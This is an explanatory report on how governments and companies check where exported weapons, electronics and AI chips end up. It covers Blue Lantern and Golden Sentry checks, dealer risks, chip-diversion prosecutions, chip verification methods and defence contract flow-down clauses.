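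Few findings are referred to the directorate's compliance office. Between fiscal 2013 and 2021 the programme conducted 4,361 checks and referred 85 unfavourable results, equal to about 2 percent of checks. Over the same period, exporters and others voluntarily disclosed 8,547 potential violations to that office. GAO reports that these disclosures are the main way the department learns of possible breaches. They are a poor substitute for checks abroad because they typically concern the exporter's own conduct, such as shipping some items its licence didn't cover, and an exporter cannot disclose a resale it doesn't know about.

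### What 1 percent coverage means for a buyer

The 281 checks begun in fiscal 2021 covered about 1.5 percent of the 19,125 authorisations and authorisation requests. The department has historically checked about 1 percent a year.

If officials checked 1 percent of licences, chosen at random, a buyer that diverted the goods on one licence would have a 99 percent chance of escaping a check on it. Over ten such licences, the chance of escaping every time would be 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90 percent, which leaves roughly a 10 percent chance of at least one check. The buyer would need 69 licences before a check became more likely than not. At the 2021 coverage, the risk over ten licences would be about 14 percent.

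A check can fail to expose diversion. If 1 percent of licences were checked and each check had an even chance of exposing the diversion, a buyer who diverted goods under ten licences would have about a 5 percent chance of being caught.

Blue Lantern officials target their checks rather than choosing licences at random, which greatly changes a buyer's chance of being checked. Suppose officials can check 100 of 10,000 licences, and 500 of the 10,000 show some warning sign. If they use all 100 checks on those 500, each has a 20 percent chance of selection. A buyer holding ten of them has an 89 percent chance of at least one check, while a buyer whose ten licences show no warning sign has no chance of one.

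Officials could hold back 20 of the 100 checks and spread them at random over the other 9,500 licences. The suspicious buyer's risk of being checked would fall slightly, to about 83 percent, while the other buyer's would rise from zero to about 2 percent. The deterrent would be weak, but no buyer could be certain of escaping a check.

The same example shows why the unfavourable rate cannot be a diversion rate, even if every unfavourable finding were a real diversion. Suppose buyers divert the goods on 30 of the 500 suspicious licences and 20 of the other 9,500, so the true diversion rate is 0.5 percent. Officials who checked only suspicious licences would find diversion in about 6 percent of cases, 12 times the true rate. They would also miss the other 20 diversions. Random checks on the other 9,500 licences could find them, but it would take about 475 checks on average to find one, more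 than the whole programme begins in a year.

In fiscal 2022, the directorate closed 36 cases involving firearms and found three unfavourable, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter. That is a rate of 8 percent, compared with 30 percent for all goods. The rate for firearms may have been lower because foreign buyers of firearms were more reliable than buyers of aircraft parts, or because officials checked firearms buyers on weaker suspicions, and the published figures fit either explanation.

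Targeting works best against a buyer that has already attracted notice. After one unfavourable finding, the buyer goes on the watch list, and its risk rises with each new application. A trafficker can respond by registering a new company, although an unfamiliar name is also a warning sign. An established distributor with a clean record and ordinary orders is the least likely to face a check. Giving such distributors low priority is usually right, but it means officials rely on them to keep following the rules.

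### Golden Sentry and the serial numbers

Golden Sentry officers have an easier job at the start because the buyer is a government and the US government was a party to the sale. The Defense Department's Defense Security Cooperation Agency oversees the programme, and military staff at US embassies carry out the checks at two levels.

Routine monitoring requires little of embassy military staff. According to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), they must look at a US-supplied item at least once a quarter, and they do so during other duties. Officers visiting a base might see American helicopters under maintenance and fill in a form afterwards. Even so, one officer noticed markings on some vehicles that suggested the partner government had moved them to a unit the United States had not approved.

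Enhanced monitoring applies to designated sensitive items, such as certain missiles and night-vision devices. Every year, staff inspect the security of the storage site and check the serial numbers in the inventory against the list of items the United States delivered. If somebody sold ten of 100 night-vision devices and replaced them with older ones, the count would still be correct, but an officer would find ten serial numbers that weren't on the list. One officer told GAO that he also examined the seals on missile containers and, if a seal was broken, checked the missile for tampering.

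This is much stronger evidence than a letter from a ministry. It works because the goods are few, numbered and supposed to stay in known places. But it only shows what an inspector can see in a storeroom. GAO found in 2022 that the Defense Department had not designed its monitoring to detect use for an unauthorised purpose. A unit can use a missile launcher for something the agreement forbids and still have it in place on inspection day, with the correct number and an intact lock.

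Inspectors also need access. Several embassy teams told GAO that fighting or host government restrictions kept them away from storage sites. Since 2022 the rules have let partner governments in hostile environments count the items themselves and report the results. This is better than no count, but it relies on the party being inspected to report accurately.

### What happens after somebody reports a problem

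Finding a missing weapon achieves little unless an official decides what to do about it. GAO's 2025 audit examined this stage for government-to-government transfers only. By February 2025, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency had recorded 158 incidents that might have violated a transfer agreement, most of them reported to the State Department since 2019. The State Department is responsible for investigating them.

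Some of the information came from outside the inspections. Officials learned of 12 incidents from news or social media, 15 from reports that foreign governments made to embassy teams, and two through intelligence channels.

The records of the investigations were poor. Of the 158 incidents, 53 were still open, and 23 of those had reached the State Department more than three years earlier. Of the 105 closed cases, 43 had no information about the investigators' conclusions, and another 30 had no clear finding. Only the remaining 32, fewer than a third of the closed cases, had a clear recorded outcome.

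One entry from 2022 concerned an adversary that had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile. The record gave the missile's serial number and showed the case as closed in 2024, but the responsible official told GAO that he hadn't investigated it. Another official could not remember an alleged transfer of a military vehicle to a terrorist organisation, though the case was still open five years after the incident.

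Since 2019 the State Department had told Congress about three violations. In one, the recipient had not properly secured American equipment. The other two occurred in one country, where a hostile armed group was operating American vehicles. The law requires the department to report a substantial violation that "may have occurred", but officials told GAO that they usually confirmed a violation before considering a report.

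GAO criticized the department because it could not show whether it had assessed most of the 155 incidents. That does not show that the department concealed 155 violations, since some incidents were minor and investigators decided that others broke no agreement. The lack of records also affected later sales. GAO studied 12 of the incidents more closely and found that US officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved while those incidents were under investigation. An embassy officer assessing such a sale might not have known about the open case.

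Reporting often went wrong earlier, too. The Defense Department's manual tells embassy teams to report every potential violation immediately. But the State Department had never defined which incidents it wanted to hear about, and its officials disagreed over whether a hole in a fence counted. Teams in four countries said they might first ask the host government to fix a problem such as the wrong lock. That is sensible for a lock, and officers who work with the host government every week have good reason to prefer it. But the same discretion can keep more serious cases from investigators. One potential violation took more than a year to reach the State Department. The department accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, including clear reporting rules and deadlines for investigations.

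### Israel and Ukraine

Inventories are hardest to keep during war. In December 2025 the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025) assessed how well the department had tracked sensitive items there. The published version is partly redacted and does not identify the weapons. *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (Noury, 2025) reported the audit's main findings. As of November 2024 the department had records for only 44 percent of the items under enhanced monitoring, down from 69 percent before the war in Gaza. Between October 2023 and April 2024, officials could not track 42 deliveries containing more than four million munitions, because Israeli forces had already deployed much of the equipment.

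Investigators attributed the gaps to staff shortages and the changed conditions in Israel, and The Jerusalem Post likewise reported that the intensity of the war had disrupted normal procedures. This reasonably explains the decline, but not why almost a third of the items lacked records beforehand. The auditors warned that adversaries could acquire untracked weapons, though the missing records do not show that any had. Most of the items may have been with the Israeli units that were supposed to have them, or already fired, but officials could no longer use the inventory to distinguish those items from stolen ones.

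Ukraine offers some evidence that more resources improve monitoring. The Intercept (2025) reports that early Pentagon reviews criticised the tracking of sensitive items there, but later ones found marked improvement after the United States expanded enhanced monitoring and added staff. Ukraine's cooperation probably helped too, since the country had a strong interest in keeping American supplies coming. The war also disrupted checks on commercial sales. The State Department suspended routine Blue Lantern visits in 2022 and consulted the Ukrainian embassy in Washington instead, then resumed visits the next year where security allowed.

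### On-site inspections by Switzerland and Germany

Switzerland and Germany also inspect exported weapons abroad, but on a much smaller scale, visiting a few countries a year. Both require the buyer to agree to inspections in its end-use certificate, so a buyer that refuses one breaks a written promise. Switzerland introduced this right in 2012, the year Swiss grenades turned up in Syria. Germany started with a pilot programme and made its first inspection in 2017, in India, concentrating on small arms supplied to government buyers.

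These visits work more like a Golden Sentry inventory than a typical Blue Lantern inquiry, because the inspectors go to see the weapons. The narrow scope helps, since an inspector can reasonably hope to see every sniper rifle in one police armoury. The inspector would learn far less by visiting a wholesaler that had sold its stock to 50 shops.

### Past the named recipient

The federal rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *End-use monitoring*, makes all exports under the State Department's arms regulations subject to Blue Lantern, so it leaves no formal gap after the first delivery. In practice, officials start with the names on the licence. If the interior ministry in the earlier example had sold its 200 machine guns, a post-shipment visit could establish that they were gone, but the embassy would have to rely on the ministry's answer or begin a new inquiry to find the new holder.

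Golden Sentry has the same limit. Its annual inspection takes place at the recipient government's storage site, and nobody visits an unknown second holder. Swiss and German inspectors also go to the end user named in the certificate. If a Golden Sentry missile turns up on a battlefield, though, an investigator can use its serial number to identify the government that received it.

Since fiscal 2019, Blue Lantern officials have reviewed the management and security controls of foreign defence companies in certain countries after another foreign company acquires them. They had done about 50 of these reviews by the time of GAO's 2023 audit. An acquisition can change who controls weapons without moving them, which licensing officials could not anticipate when they issued the original licence. Anthropic's rule against companies with majority owners in unsupported regions addresses a similar risk,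 although Anthropic applies it to customers generally and Blue Lantern officials review selected acquisitions.

When the named recipient is a seller, much depends on what the visiting officer tells it. During the 2018 fieldwork, the State Department's inspector general watched an embassy officer check a firearms dealer. The officer was supposed to tell the dealer that it could not re-export or retransfer American weapons without authorisation, and that US officials might return with more questions. She did neither, because she didn't know the procedure required it. She could still confirm that the dealer was a real business, but she didn't inform it of the limits on reselling the weapons.

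## What happens when the approved buyer is a dealer

A firearms dealer named on an export licence can pass every check described so far, because the dealer exists, ordered the guns and received them. The risk of diversion lies with the dealer's customers. The licence doesn't name them, so the exporting government still won't know who has the guns.

Inspecting the dealer reveals little about where the goods end up. According to GAO, when Commerce officials check a party that isn't the end user, they verify only that the party has met its own obligations. A freight forwarder passes if it transferred the goods properly, wherever they went afterwards, and a dealer would presumably pass if it had secure storage and orderly records.

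### Firearms sold to resellers

GAO's 2025 study compared fiscal years 2017 to 2019, the last three before Commerce took over most firearms licences, with 2021 to 2023. It used exporters' electronic declarations, excluded government-to-government sales and adjusted for inflation. Sales to resellers rose 20 percent, from $590 million to $705 million, while sales to government bodies fell 21 percent.

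Sales to resellers grew fastest in the countries where diversion was most likely. In April 2024 the State and Commerce departments identified 36 countries, most of them in the Western Hemisphere and Africa, as high-risk destinations for firearms, based on factors such as trafficking, corruption and state fragility. Sales to resellers in those countries rose 72 percent, or $30 million, which implies a rise from roughly $42 million to $72 million. All recipients there bought $101 million of US firearms in the later period, so resellers accounted for about 70 percent of sales.

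These figures are the value of exports, because the quantities in the export data were too inconsistent for GAO to count guns. Some of the growth may therefore reflect more expensive guns. A before-and-after comparison also can't show that the change of department caused the increase.

In 2023, State Department officials identified 43 resellers or distributors of high-value firearms in Guatemala, where the World Bank estimated that more than half the population lived in poverty. That many dealers made little sense for the local market. The officials noticed this warning sign only by looking across many applications, since an officer handling a single application might have found nothing wrong with that dealer.

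The political killing that Commerce officials described to GAO, of an Ecuadorian presidential candidate, also happened in 2023. The firearm had been legally exported to Peru under a Commerce licence. Commerce found that the cases that worried it largely involved non-government buyers.

### Who visits the dealers

Commerce's licensing bureau, BIS, relies mainly on export control officers, law enforcement staff stationed abroad. In October 2024 it had 11 of these posts, and 26 of the 36 high-risk countries were outside the areas they covered. Most of the Western Hemisphere and Africa had no assigned officer, although those regions accounted for 42 percent of the firearms applications Commerce approved in fiscal years 2021 through 2023.

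The officers carried out about 55 percent of firearms checks in those years. Special agents sent from the United States did another 38 percent, on trips of about two weeks, usually between May and September. These teams could rarely do pre-licence checks, which BIS wants within 14 days. Diplomatic staff did the remaining 7 percent, most of them pre-licence checks.

Some of those diplomats had a conflict of interest. They worked for the International Trade Administration, the part of Commerce that helps American companies sell abroad. One of its officers might introduce a US manufacturer to a local distributor, then have to decide whether that distributor was a safe customer. Trade officers carried out 14 firearms checks in ten countries, and in six of those countries they did every firearms check. In 11 of the 14 checks, the officer also represented the SHOT Show, an American firearms trade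 fair, and was supposed to recruit foreign businesses to attend. Twice, the officer registered a business for the fair while checking it.

The fourteen checks are only about 5 percent of the total, and GAO based its criticism on the incentive, without proof that any of them reached the wrong result. But a dealer check depends heavily on the visitor's judgement, because the visitor cannot inspect the eventual users.

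According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*, the bureau completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. That is nearly five times as many as Blue Lantern began that year. Only 54 took place before the licence decision, and BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, or roughly 565 for every pre-licence check. The other 1,786 were post-shipment verifications, which work badly when the buyer is a dealer. If the rifles are still in the shop, they haven't reached a user, and if they are gone, the officer has to rely on the dealer's sales records.

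BIS asked Congress for money to hire 18 more control officers in fiscal 2026, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). All 12 recommendations in GAO's firearms study remain open. State and Commerce did renew their watch-list sharing agreement, which had lapsed in 2022 without either noticing for about two weeks. But as of April 2026, Commerce had given GAO no update on whether it needed officers in the regions its officers don't cover, or on rules for staff who both promote and inspect the same buyers.

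### The 2024 firearms rule and its repeal

Commerce had already tried a blunter method. In October 2023 it stopped issuing new firearms licences for buyers outside government while it reviewed its policy. In May 2024 it adopted a presumption of denial for such buyers in the 36 high-risk countries, meaning it would refuse a licence unless the exporter showed that the particular sale carried no substantial risk. It revoked existing licences for those buyers from 1 July 2024.

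The rule also shortened most firearms licences from four years to one and required more documents, including purchase orders for some countries. Commerce generally limited the licensed quantity to the amount on the order. That stops a dealer from getting permission for 1,000 rifles when it has ordered only 100, but the order doesn't identify who will buy those 100 from the dealer. Only the presumption of denial dealt with the unknown customers, by blocking most sales to the dealer.

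BIS repealed almost all of this in September 2025. It argued that the policy had handed overseas markets to foreign manufacturers "with no benefit to national security", and that repeal would create export opportunities worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. According to *BIS Rescinds Biden-Era Firearms Export Rule* (2025), applicants for most licences no longer have to upload purchase orders, import permits or identity documents, though BIS can still ask for them.

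The argument about foreign manufacturers has some merit, since a dealer who can't buy American pistols may buy someone else's. But the promised gains probably don't come mainly from the 36 countries. GAO's figures put all US firearms exports there at an average of about $34 million a year, although the repealed rule also covered ammunition, components, and shotguns and optics for allies. BIS later told Congress that the rule had "prohibited" firearms exports to the 36 countries. That overstates the rule, because it exempted government buyers and private buyers could still try to overcome the presumption.

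Whether the rule reduced diversion is unknown. It lasted about 16 months, and GAO's export data end before it began.

### Electronic parts bound for Russia

Investigators dismantling Russian missiles and drones in Ukraine have found Western electronics inside. Since 2022 the United States has had a policy of refusing to license such goods for Russia or Belarus, so the parts have to travel through companies in other countries. In July 2023 BIS and allied governments listed 38 types of goods that Russia sought for its weapons programmes, and by February 2024 they had extended the list to 50.

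BIS staff must work out which shipments to other countries are likely to be sent on to buyers that no licence application would name, such as a Russian missile factory. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes specialists who searched millions of shipping records by hand, which one senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". One specialist looked at transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back up to five years.

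In fiscal 2022 and 2023, officers carried out 676 checks mainly related to Russia or Belarus. They rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified, meaning that the officer couldn't complete the check, for example because the company refused to cooperate or wasn't at its address. The unverified cases deserve at least as much attention as the unfavourable ones, because a company that exists only on paper has no premises to inspect.

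In one case, a company did not respond and had no location in Hong Kong, where the main recipient was supposedly based. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, which BIS uses to warn exporters that it couldn't confirm a company's legitimacy, but the specialist never nominated it. BIS also left 15 of the 94 unverified parties off its internal watch list, and took more than a year after closing the check to add 23 others. Until a party was on the watch list, a new licence application naming it would not have triggered the extra screening.

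The problem extends beyond Russia. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment verifications for 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024, or about one for every 14,600. The 9.3 million include many ordinary goods, so coverage of sensitive items must have been higher. But BIS never carried out 23 of the 642 verifications, and its managers learned this from the auditors.

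### AI chips and front companies

The chips used to train and run AI models also pass through several sellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how chips from Nvidia, an American chip designer, reach their users. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, and some buy from companies that build its chips into servers, such as Super Micro and Dell. Others buy from resellers, which get their stock from a few large distributors. The resellers are numerous, often small, and spread around the world.

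Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does later unless they know that it intends to divert the chips. They must ask questions if they see a warning sign, so they can't protect themselves by avoiding the subject. A foreign reseller is also liable under American law, but US officials may have no access to its records, and a criminal case usually requires its home country to extradite a suspect.

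EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) summarises prosecutions of 14 people. In a Tampa case, the supposed buyer was a property company, Janford Realtor, that had never completed a property deal. In Los Angeles, prosecutors described shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. Exports to those countries didn't need licences at the time, so the paperwork looked valid when the goods left. In Houston, prosecutors alleged that a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a nonexistent brand, SANDKYAN. Some defendants have pleaded guilty, others still face unproven charges, and in one case the court excluded key evidence.

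The largest case concerns $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers that prosecutors say went to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. In March 2026 they charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Steven Chang, who had run its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia. On 8 December the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against another defendant, Sam Shao, and alleged that some of the diversion was on behalf of a company called Megaspeed "and its customers". If that is right, Megaspeed was not the only buyer the front companies concealed.

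According to the original indictment, the conspirators also got past two inspections. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's site. Prosecutors say these were nonworking dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. In December, on the eve of a Commerce inspection, Sun and others were recorded using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers from one machine to another. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

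Golden Sentry inventories rely on serial numbers, which work well when the holder is a government with little reason to fake them, but a front company has a strong reason to do so. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the machines run, look for tampered labels and check the identity of the people showing them round.

Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS cited the risk of diversion. Fourteen months earlier, BIS had dropped its country-based restriction on firearms dealers. The chip rule is milder than a presumption of denial, and it would have closed the gap in the Los Angeles case. It can't expose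 a front company on its own, because exporters can also name a front company on a licence application.

### Checking the chip instead of the seller

Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that the government or industry could introduce within about a year to verify chip exports. The table gives their effectiveness ratings for six of the ten methods.

| Method | What the checker does | Rating | Main weakness |
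| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Export documents | Traces a sample of chips through invoices and shipping papers | Low | Sellers can forge papers, and foreign resellers' records are hard to get |
| On-site inspection | Visits the data centre and compares serial numbers | High | Expensive, and the holder can stage dummy servers |
| Remote video inspection | Watches a live feed from the data centre | Medium | The holder can fake the video |
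| Random return request | Tells the owner to send in particular chips at short notice | High | Needs a current record of who owns each chip |
| Response delay | Times a chip's reply to a server in a known place | High | The chip must be installed and connected |
| Enhanced customer checks | Looks for hidden owners before the sale | Medium | Cannot monitor the buyer afterwards |

Export enforcers don't yet use random return requests or response delays, so their high ratings don't rest on a record of catching diverters.

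For a return request, BIS would pick chips at random from a register and give each owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or similar office. The short deadline makes it hard to fetch a chip back from another country. Suppose a company had secretly sent 10 percent of its chips to China, and BIS asked for 20. The chance that none of the 20 was in China would be 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12 percent, so BIS would have about an 88 percent chance of catching at least one missing chip. But the request has to go to the current owner, so if a dealer has resold the chips, BIS needs the dealer to have recorded the sale. Avellar and Grunewald concede that it may not be feasible everywhere to get foreign resellers to do this.

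Measuring response delay can show roughly where a chip is without relying on the dealer. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip replies using a secret key that identifies it. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Nvidia is developing a version of this. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

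Estimating a chip's location from how quickly it replies has several weaknesses. A chip can't reply while it sits switched off in a warehouse, so diverters could move it before anyone turns it on. Someone could delay the replies to obscure where a chip is, or use an unusually fast private line to make it seem closer than it is. Even an accurate location doesn't identify the user, since a chip in an approved data centre in Malaysia may be doing work for a customer anywhere.

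### How information is lost over three tiers

For most goods, the maker still depends on what its sellers report. In a hypothetical example, a rifle manufacturer sells to an importer, which sells to a wholesaler, which sells to a shop. The manufacturer asks for the name of every final customer, so the names must pass from the shop to the wholesaler to the importer before they reach the manufacturer. If each of the three sellers passes on accurate data for 80 percent of sales, and their mistakes are independent, the manufacturer ends up with accurate data for 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about half of all sales.

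The share of sales for which the manufacturer has good data depends on whether the tiers fail independently. It would be 80 percent if every tier failed on the same difficult sales, but only 40 percent if no two tiers failed on the same sale.

Selective lying is a worse problem than carelessness. Suppose the importer and wholesaler pass on every record accurately, and the shop sells 1,000 rifles, 20 of them to traffickers. The shop reports 980 customers truthfully and invents names for the other 20. The manufacturer's records are then 98 percent accurate but contain none of the traffickers' names. In the careless chain, where only about half the records were accurate, the manufacturer could have expected to receive the real names of about ten of the 20.

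A careless shop also tends to leave blanks in its records, which the manufacturer can ask about, whereas a dishonest shop can invent a customer who looks like any other. Traffickers can choose where to shop, so if 49 out of 50 shops refuse them, they can take all their business to the fiftieth. The manufacturer would then have to find the one shop that lies, and knowing the average honesty of the 50 would help very little.

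The manufacturer can shorten the chain by collecting customers' details directly, for instance by requiring registration before a warranty takes effect. At the same 80 percent accuracy, one direct report would give it good data for 80 percent of sales instead of 51 percent. Anthropic's direct accounts for customers of the Claude Platform on AWS shorten the chain in the same way. A front company can still register under a false purpose, but the maker can then question it without going through the seller.

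### What a recovered item reveals

When police recover a rifle with a serial number, they can ask the manufacturer who bought it, then ask each buyer who came next until one has no record or won't answer. This can establish a route, such as the one from the United States through Peru to the killing in Ecuador. The last company known to have held the item is an obvious place to look for the diversion, although an earlier seller may have falsified its records. If several recovered items trace back to the same small distributor, investigators have a much stronger lead than any single item would give them.

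Small electronic parts are harder to trace because a cheap microchip often carries only a part number and a batch code, and one batch may include thousands of identical chips sold to many customers. The manufacturer may be able to tell which distributors received the batch, but not which one supplied a particular missile factory.

Neither kind of tracing shows what share of exports is diverted. Ten servers found in China could be the only ten that went there, or ten out of 10,000. Investigators also find more where they look harder, so recoveries may rise only because they have started looking.

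Prosecutors can sometimes work out what share of a single consignment was diverted. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with advanced Nvidia chips had entered China. That is 57 percent, but like the results of Blue Lantern's targeted checks, it doesn't show how common diversion is among sales that nobody suspected. If prosecutors prove the $2.5 billion figure in the Super Micro case, at least that much equipment was involved, but nobody knows how much more was diverted through undiscovered schemes.

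Estimating the overall share of goods diverted would require a random sample of everything sold, including sales that nobody suspects. For chips, return requests could supply that sample. If BIS drew 500 chips at random from a complete register and the owners failed to produce 25, about 5 percent of all registered chips would probably be missing, though some might be broken or delayed rather than diverted. BIS has no such register, and according to the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, it has no real ability to measure how much its end-use checks improve compliance.

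## Passing conditions down a chain of defence and export contracts

A seller that can't identify its dealer's customers can still try to bind them by contract. It can require the dealer to put certain terms into its sales contracts, and require each later buyer to do the same. Lawyers call these terms flow-down clauses. The US Defense Department relies on them when it buys weapons, because its suppliers share military drawings with companies it has never dealt with.

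### Why the main contract isn't enough

Suppose the Defense Department buys aircraft from a manufacturer, which orders landing gear from another company. That company orders metal parts from a machine shop, which sends them to a plating firm. Defence contractors call the manufacturer the prime contractor and count tiers down from it, so the plating firm is the third tier. If the plating firm leaves the Department's drawings on an unprotected server, the Department can't ordinarily sue it for breach of the aircraft contract, because the firm never signed that contract. The Department could claim against the manufacturer, which could claim against the landing-gear company, and so on down, but only if each contract in the chain required the drawings to be protected.

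A flow-down clause puts that agreement into every contract. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a memo that changes the Department's standard contract terms, includes a clause that bans equipment from Huawei, ZTE and certain other suppliers in systems for nuclear deterrence and homeland defence. Its last paragraph requires the contractor to insert the substance of the clause, "including this paragraph (e)", in all its subcontracts. Each subcontractor must then do the same, so the clause can bind the plating firm without the Department learning the firm's name. But if the landing-gear company leaves the clause out, the machine shop has no duty to pass it on, and the plating firm will probably never see it.

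Copying a clause can also change who may enforce it. Government clauses refer to "the Government" and "the Contractor", so a company that puts them in a purchase order has to say who these terms now refer to. Crowley (2024), a shipping company, substitutes "Buyer" for "Government" in its terms for suppliers. On its own, this would give Crowley the government's rights over the supplier and leave the government with none. Crowley avoids this by also giving the US Government all the buyer's rights and remedies. If a company forgot this addition, the government would have to depend on the buyer. Suppliers can't bypass their customer either. Mercury Systems' *Flowdown Provisions for Commercial Items (FAR Part 12)* rules out any direct action by the seller against the government.

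Some companies copy more clauses into their contracts than they need. Bally Ribbon's *U.S. Government Provisions and Clauses for Orders under U.S. Government Contracts* (2024) covers orders "at any tier" and is meant to include every government clause that might apply. This makes omissions less likely, but a small supplier may sign a long list without knowing which clauses affect it.

### Copying, checking and inspecting

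The Huawei clause mainly requires contractors to copy it into their subcontracts. They must also check a list of excluded companies and report any banned equipment within three business days of discovering it, but they don't have to inspect their suppliers.

The Department's cybersecurity certification scheme also requires a contractor to make sure that a subcontractor has the right security status before awarding it a subcontract, according to the law blog Byte Back. This should rule out a supplier without that status before it receives any drawings.

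Government inspectors need a separate right to enter the supplier's premises. Another Department clause requires contractors to give officials access to their "facilities, systems, and personnel" for a security assessment, and to include the same requirement in their subcontracts, except those for off-the-shelf commercial goods. Officials read documents and question the company in a medium assessment, and also verify that it has carried out its security plan in a high one. The company has 14 business days to dispute the findings, after which the official score takes precedence over any other. These assessments are the nearest equivalent in defence purchasing to Golden Sentry inspections, and in principle they apply to every tier that handles the protected information.

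Officials can sometimes veto a subcontractor in advance. A standard clause for federal contracts, *52.244-2 Subcontracts*, can require a contractor to get the contracting officer's written consent before placing a particular subcontract, much as an arms buyer needs consent to a retransfer.

### The clause that protects military drawings

The most important of these terms for cybersecurity is clause 252.204-7012 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Department's purchasing rules. It protects "covered defense information", which is unclassified information that the law or government policy restricts and that a contractor receives or produces while working for the Department, such as the technical drawing of a landing-gear part. The contractor must follow the 110 security requirements in a federal standard, NIST SP 800-171, such as controlling who can log in and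 protecting removable drives.

The clause applies to nearly all of the Department's contracts except those solely for off-the-shelf products. According to ND-ISAC's *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, contractors must include the clause in subcontracts that involve covered defense information or operationally critical support. The machine shop in the example needs the clause because it works from the drawings, but a company that sells the shop standard bolts and never sees a drawing doesn't need it.

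This narrow scope spares many small firms unnecessary work, but someone has to recognise which information is covered. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports contractors' complaints that the Department marks sensitive information inconsistently. If a drawing arrives without a marking, the landing-gear company may not realise that the machine shop needs the clause.

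The reporting rule is better designed for a long chain. A company at any tier that discovers a cyber incident must report it to the Department within 72 hours. It then gives the report number to its customer, and the number is passed up the chain to the prime contractor. The Department gets the plating firm's report directly, whereas the rifle manufacturer in the earlier example had to rely on three sellers to pass on each name. Officials may not treat a report by itself as proof that the company broke the security rules, so companies have less reason to withhold reports. The rule doesn't help if the plating firm never notices a breach.

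### Self-assessment and what auditors found

For years after the security standard became binding in 2017, contractors mostly judged their own compliance. In July 2019 the Department's inspector general reported on a non-random sample of fewer than a dozen contractors. The auditors found weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and unfixed known vulnerabilities. They also found that contracting offices had no process for verifying that contractors met the standard. The inspector general was still reporting similar weaknesses in late 2023.

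The sample is too small to give a failure rate for the industry. The 2019 audit also focused on companies with Department contracts, so it provides little evidence about the tiers below. Smaller suppliers might well do worse, since they have less money for security, but that is a guess.

A company's self-assessment can differ widely from an official one. In a more recent case, the company Logzone agreed in June 2026 to pay roughly $500,000 over allegations that it had given itself a nearly perfect score. According to Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026), a Department audit had found the score wildly inaccurate.

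The Department also has trouble identifying its lower-tier suppliers. GAO reported in July 2025 that the Department relied on more than 200,000 suppliers, but that the government's main procurement database gave little information about where goods and their parts came from. Contracts often did not require contractors to supply this information, and GAO recommended that the Department test such a requirement. The study concerned dependence on foreign suppliers, but the same gap affects cybersecurity, because officials can have a contractual right to inspect the plating firm without knowing that it exists.

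### Certification, and its suspension

The Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in response to unreliable self-assessment. It began to appear in contracts in November 2025 and has three levels. Level 1 covers basic contract information and requires a self-assessment every year. Level 2 covers more sensitive unclassified information and requires an assessment every three years, either by the company itself or by an approved outside assessor. Government staff carry out assessments for Level 3. At every level, a company official must affirm each year that the company still complies, and prosecutors can use that signed statement if it is false.

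CMMC applies to subcontractors at any tier that handle information it covers, as Fenwick's *A Contractor's Primer on New DoD Cybersecurity Certification Requirements* explains. The required level depends on what information the subcontractor receives and sometimes on its customer's level. Under the rules described in Morgan Lewis' *DOD Finalizes CMMC Rules Adding Cybersecurity and False Claims Act Compliance Risks* (2025), a machine shop with sensitive drawings needs an outside assessment if the prime contractor needs one or must reach Level 3. A shop that receives only basic contract information needs only Level 1.

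Subcontractors post their results in a government database, but Cooley's *DoD Releases Long-Awaited Final Rule Implementing Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Contract Clause* (2025) notes that the Department won't share those results with prime contractors, which must verify compliance directly. The landing-gear company presumably has to ask the machine shop for proof and decide whether to believe it, and the aircraft manufacturer relies on the landing-gear company to ask.

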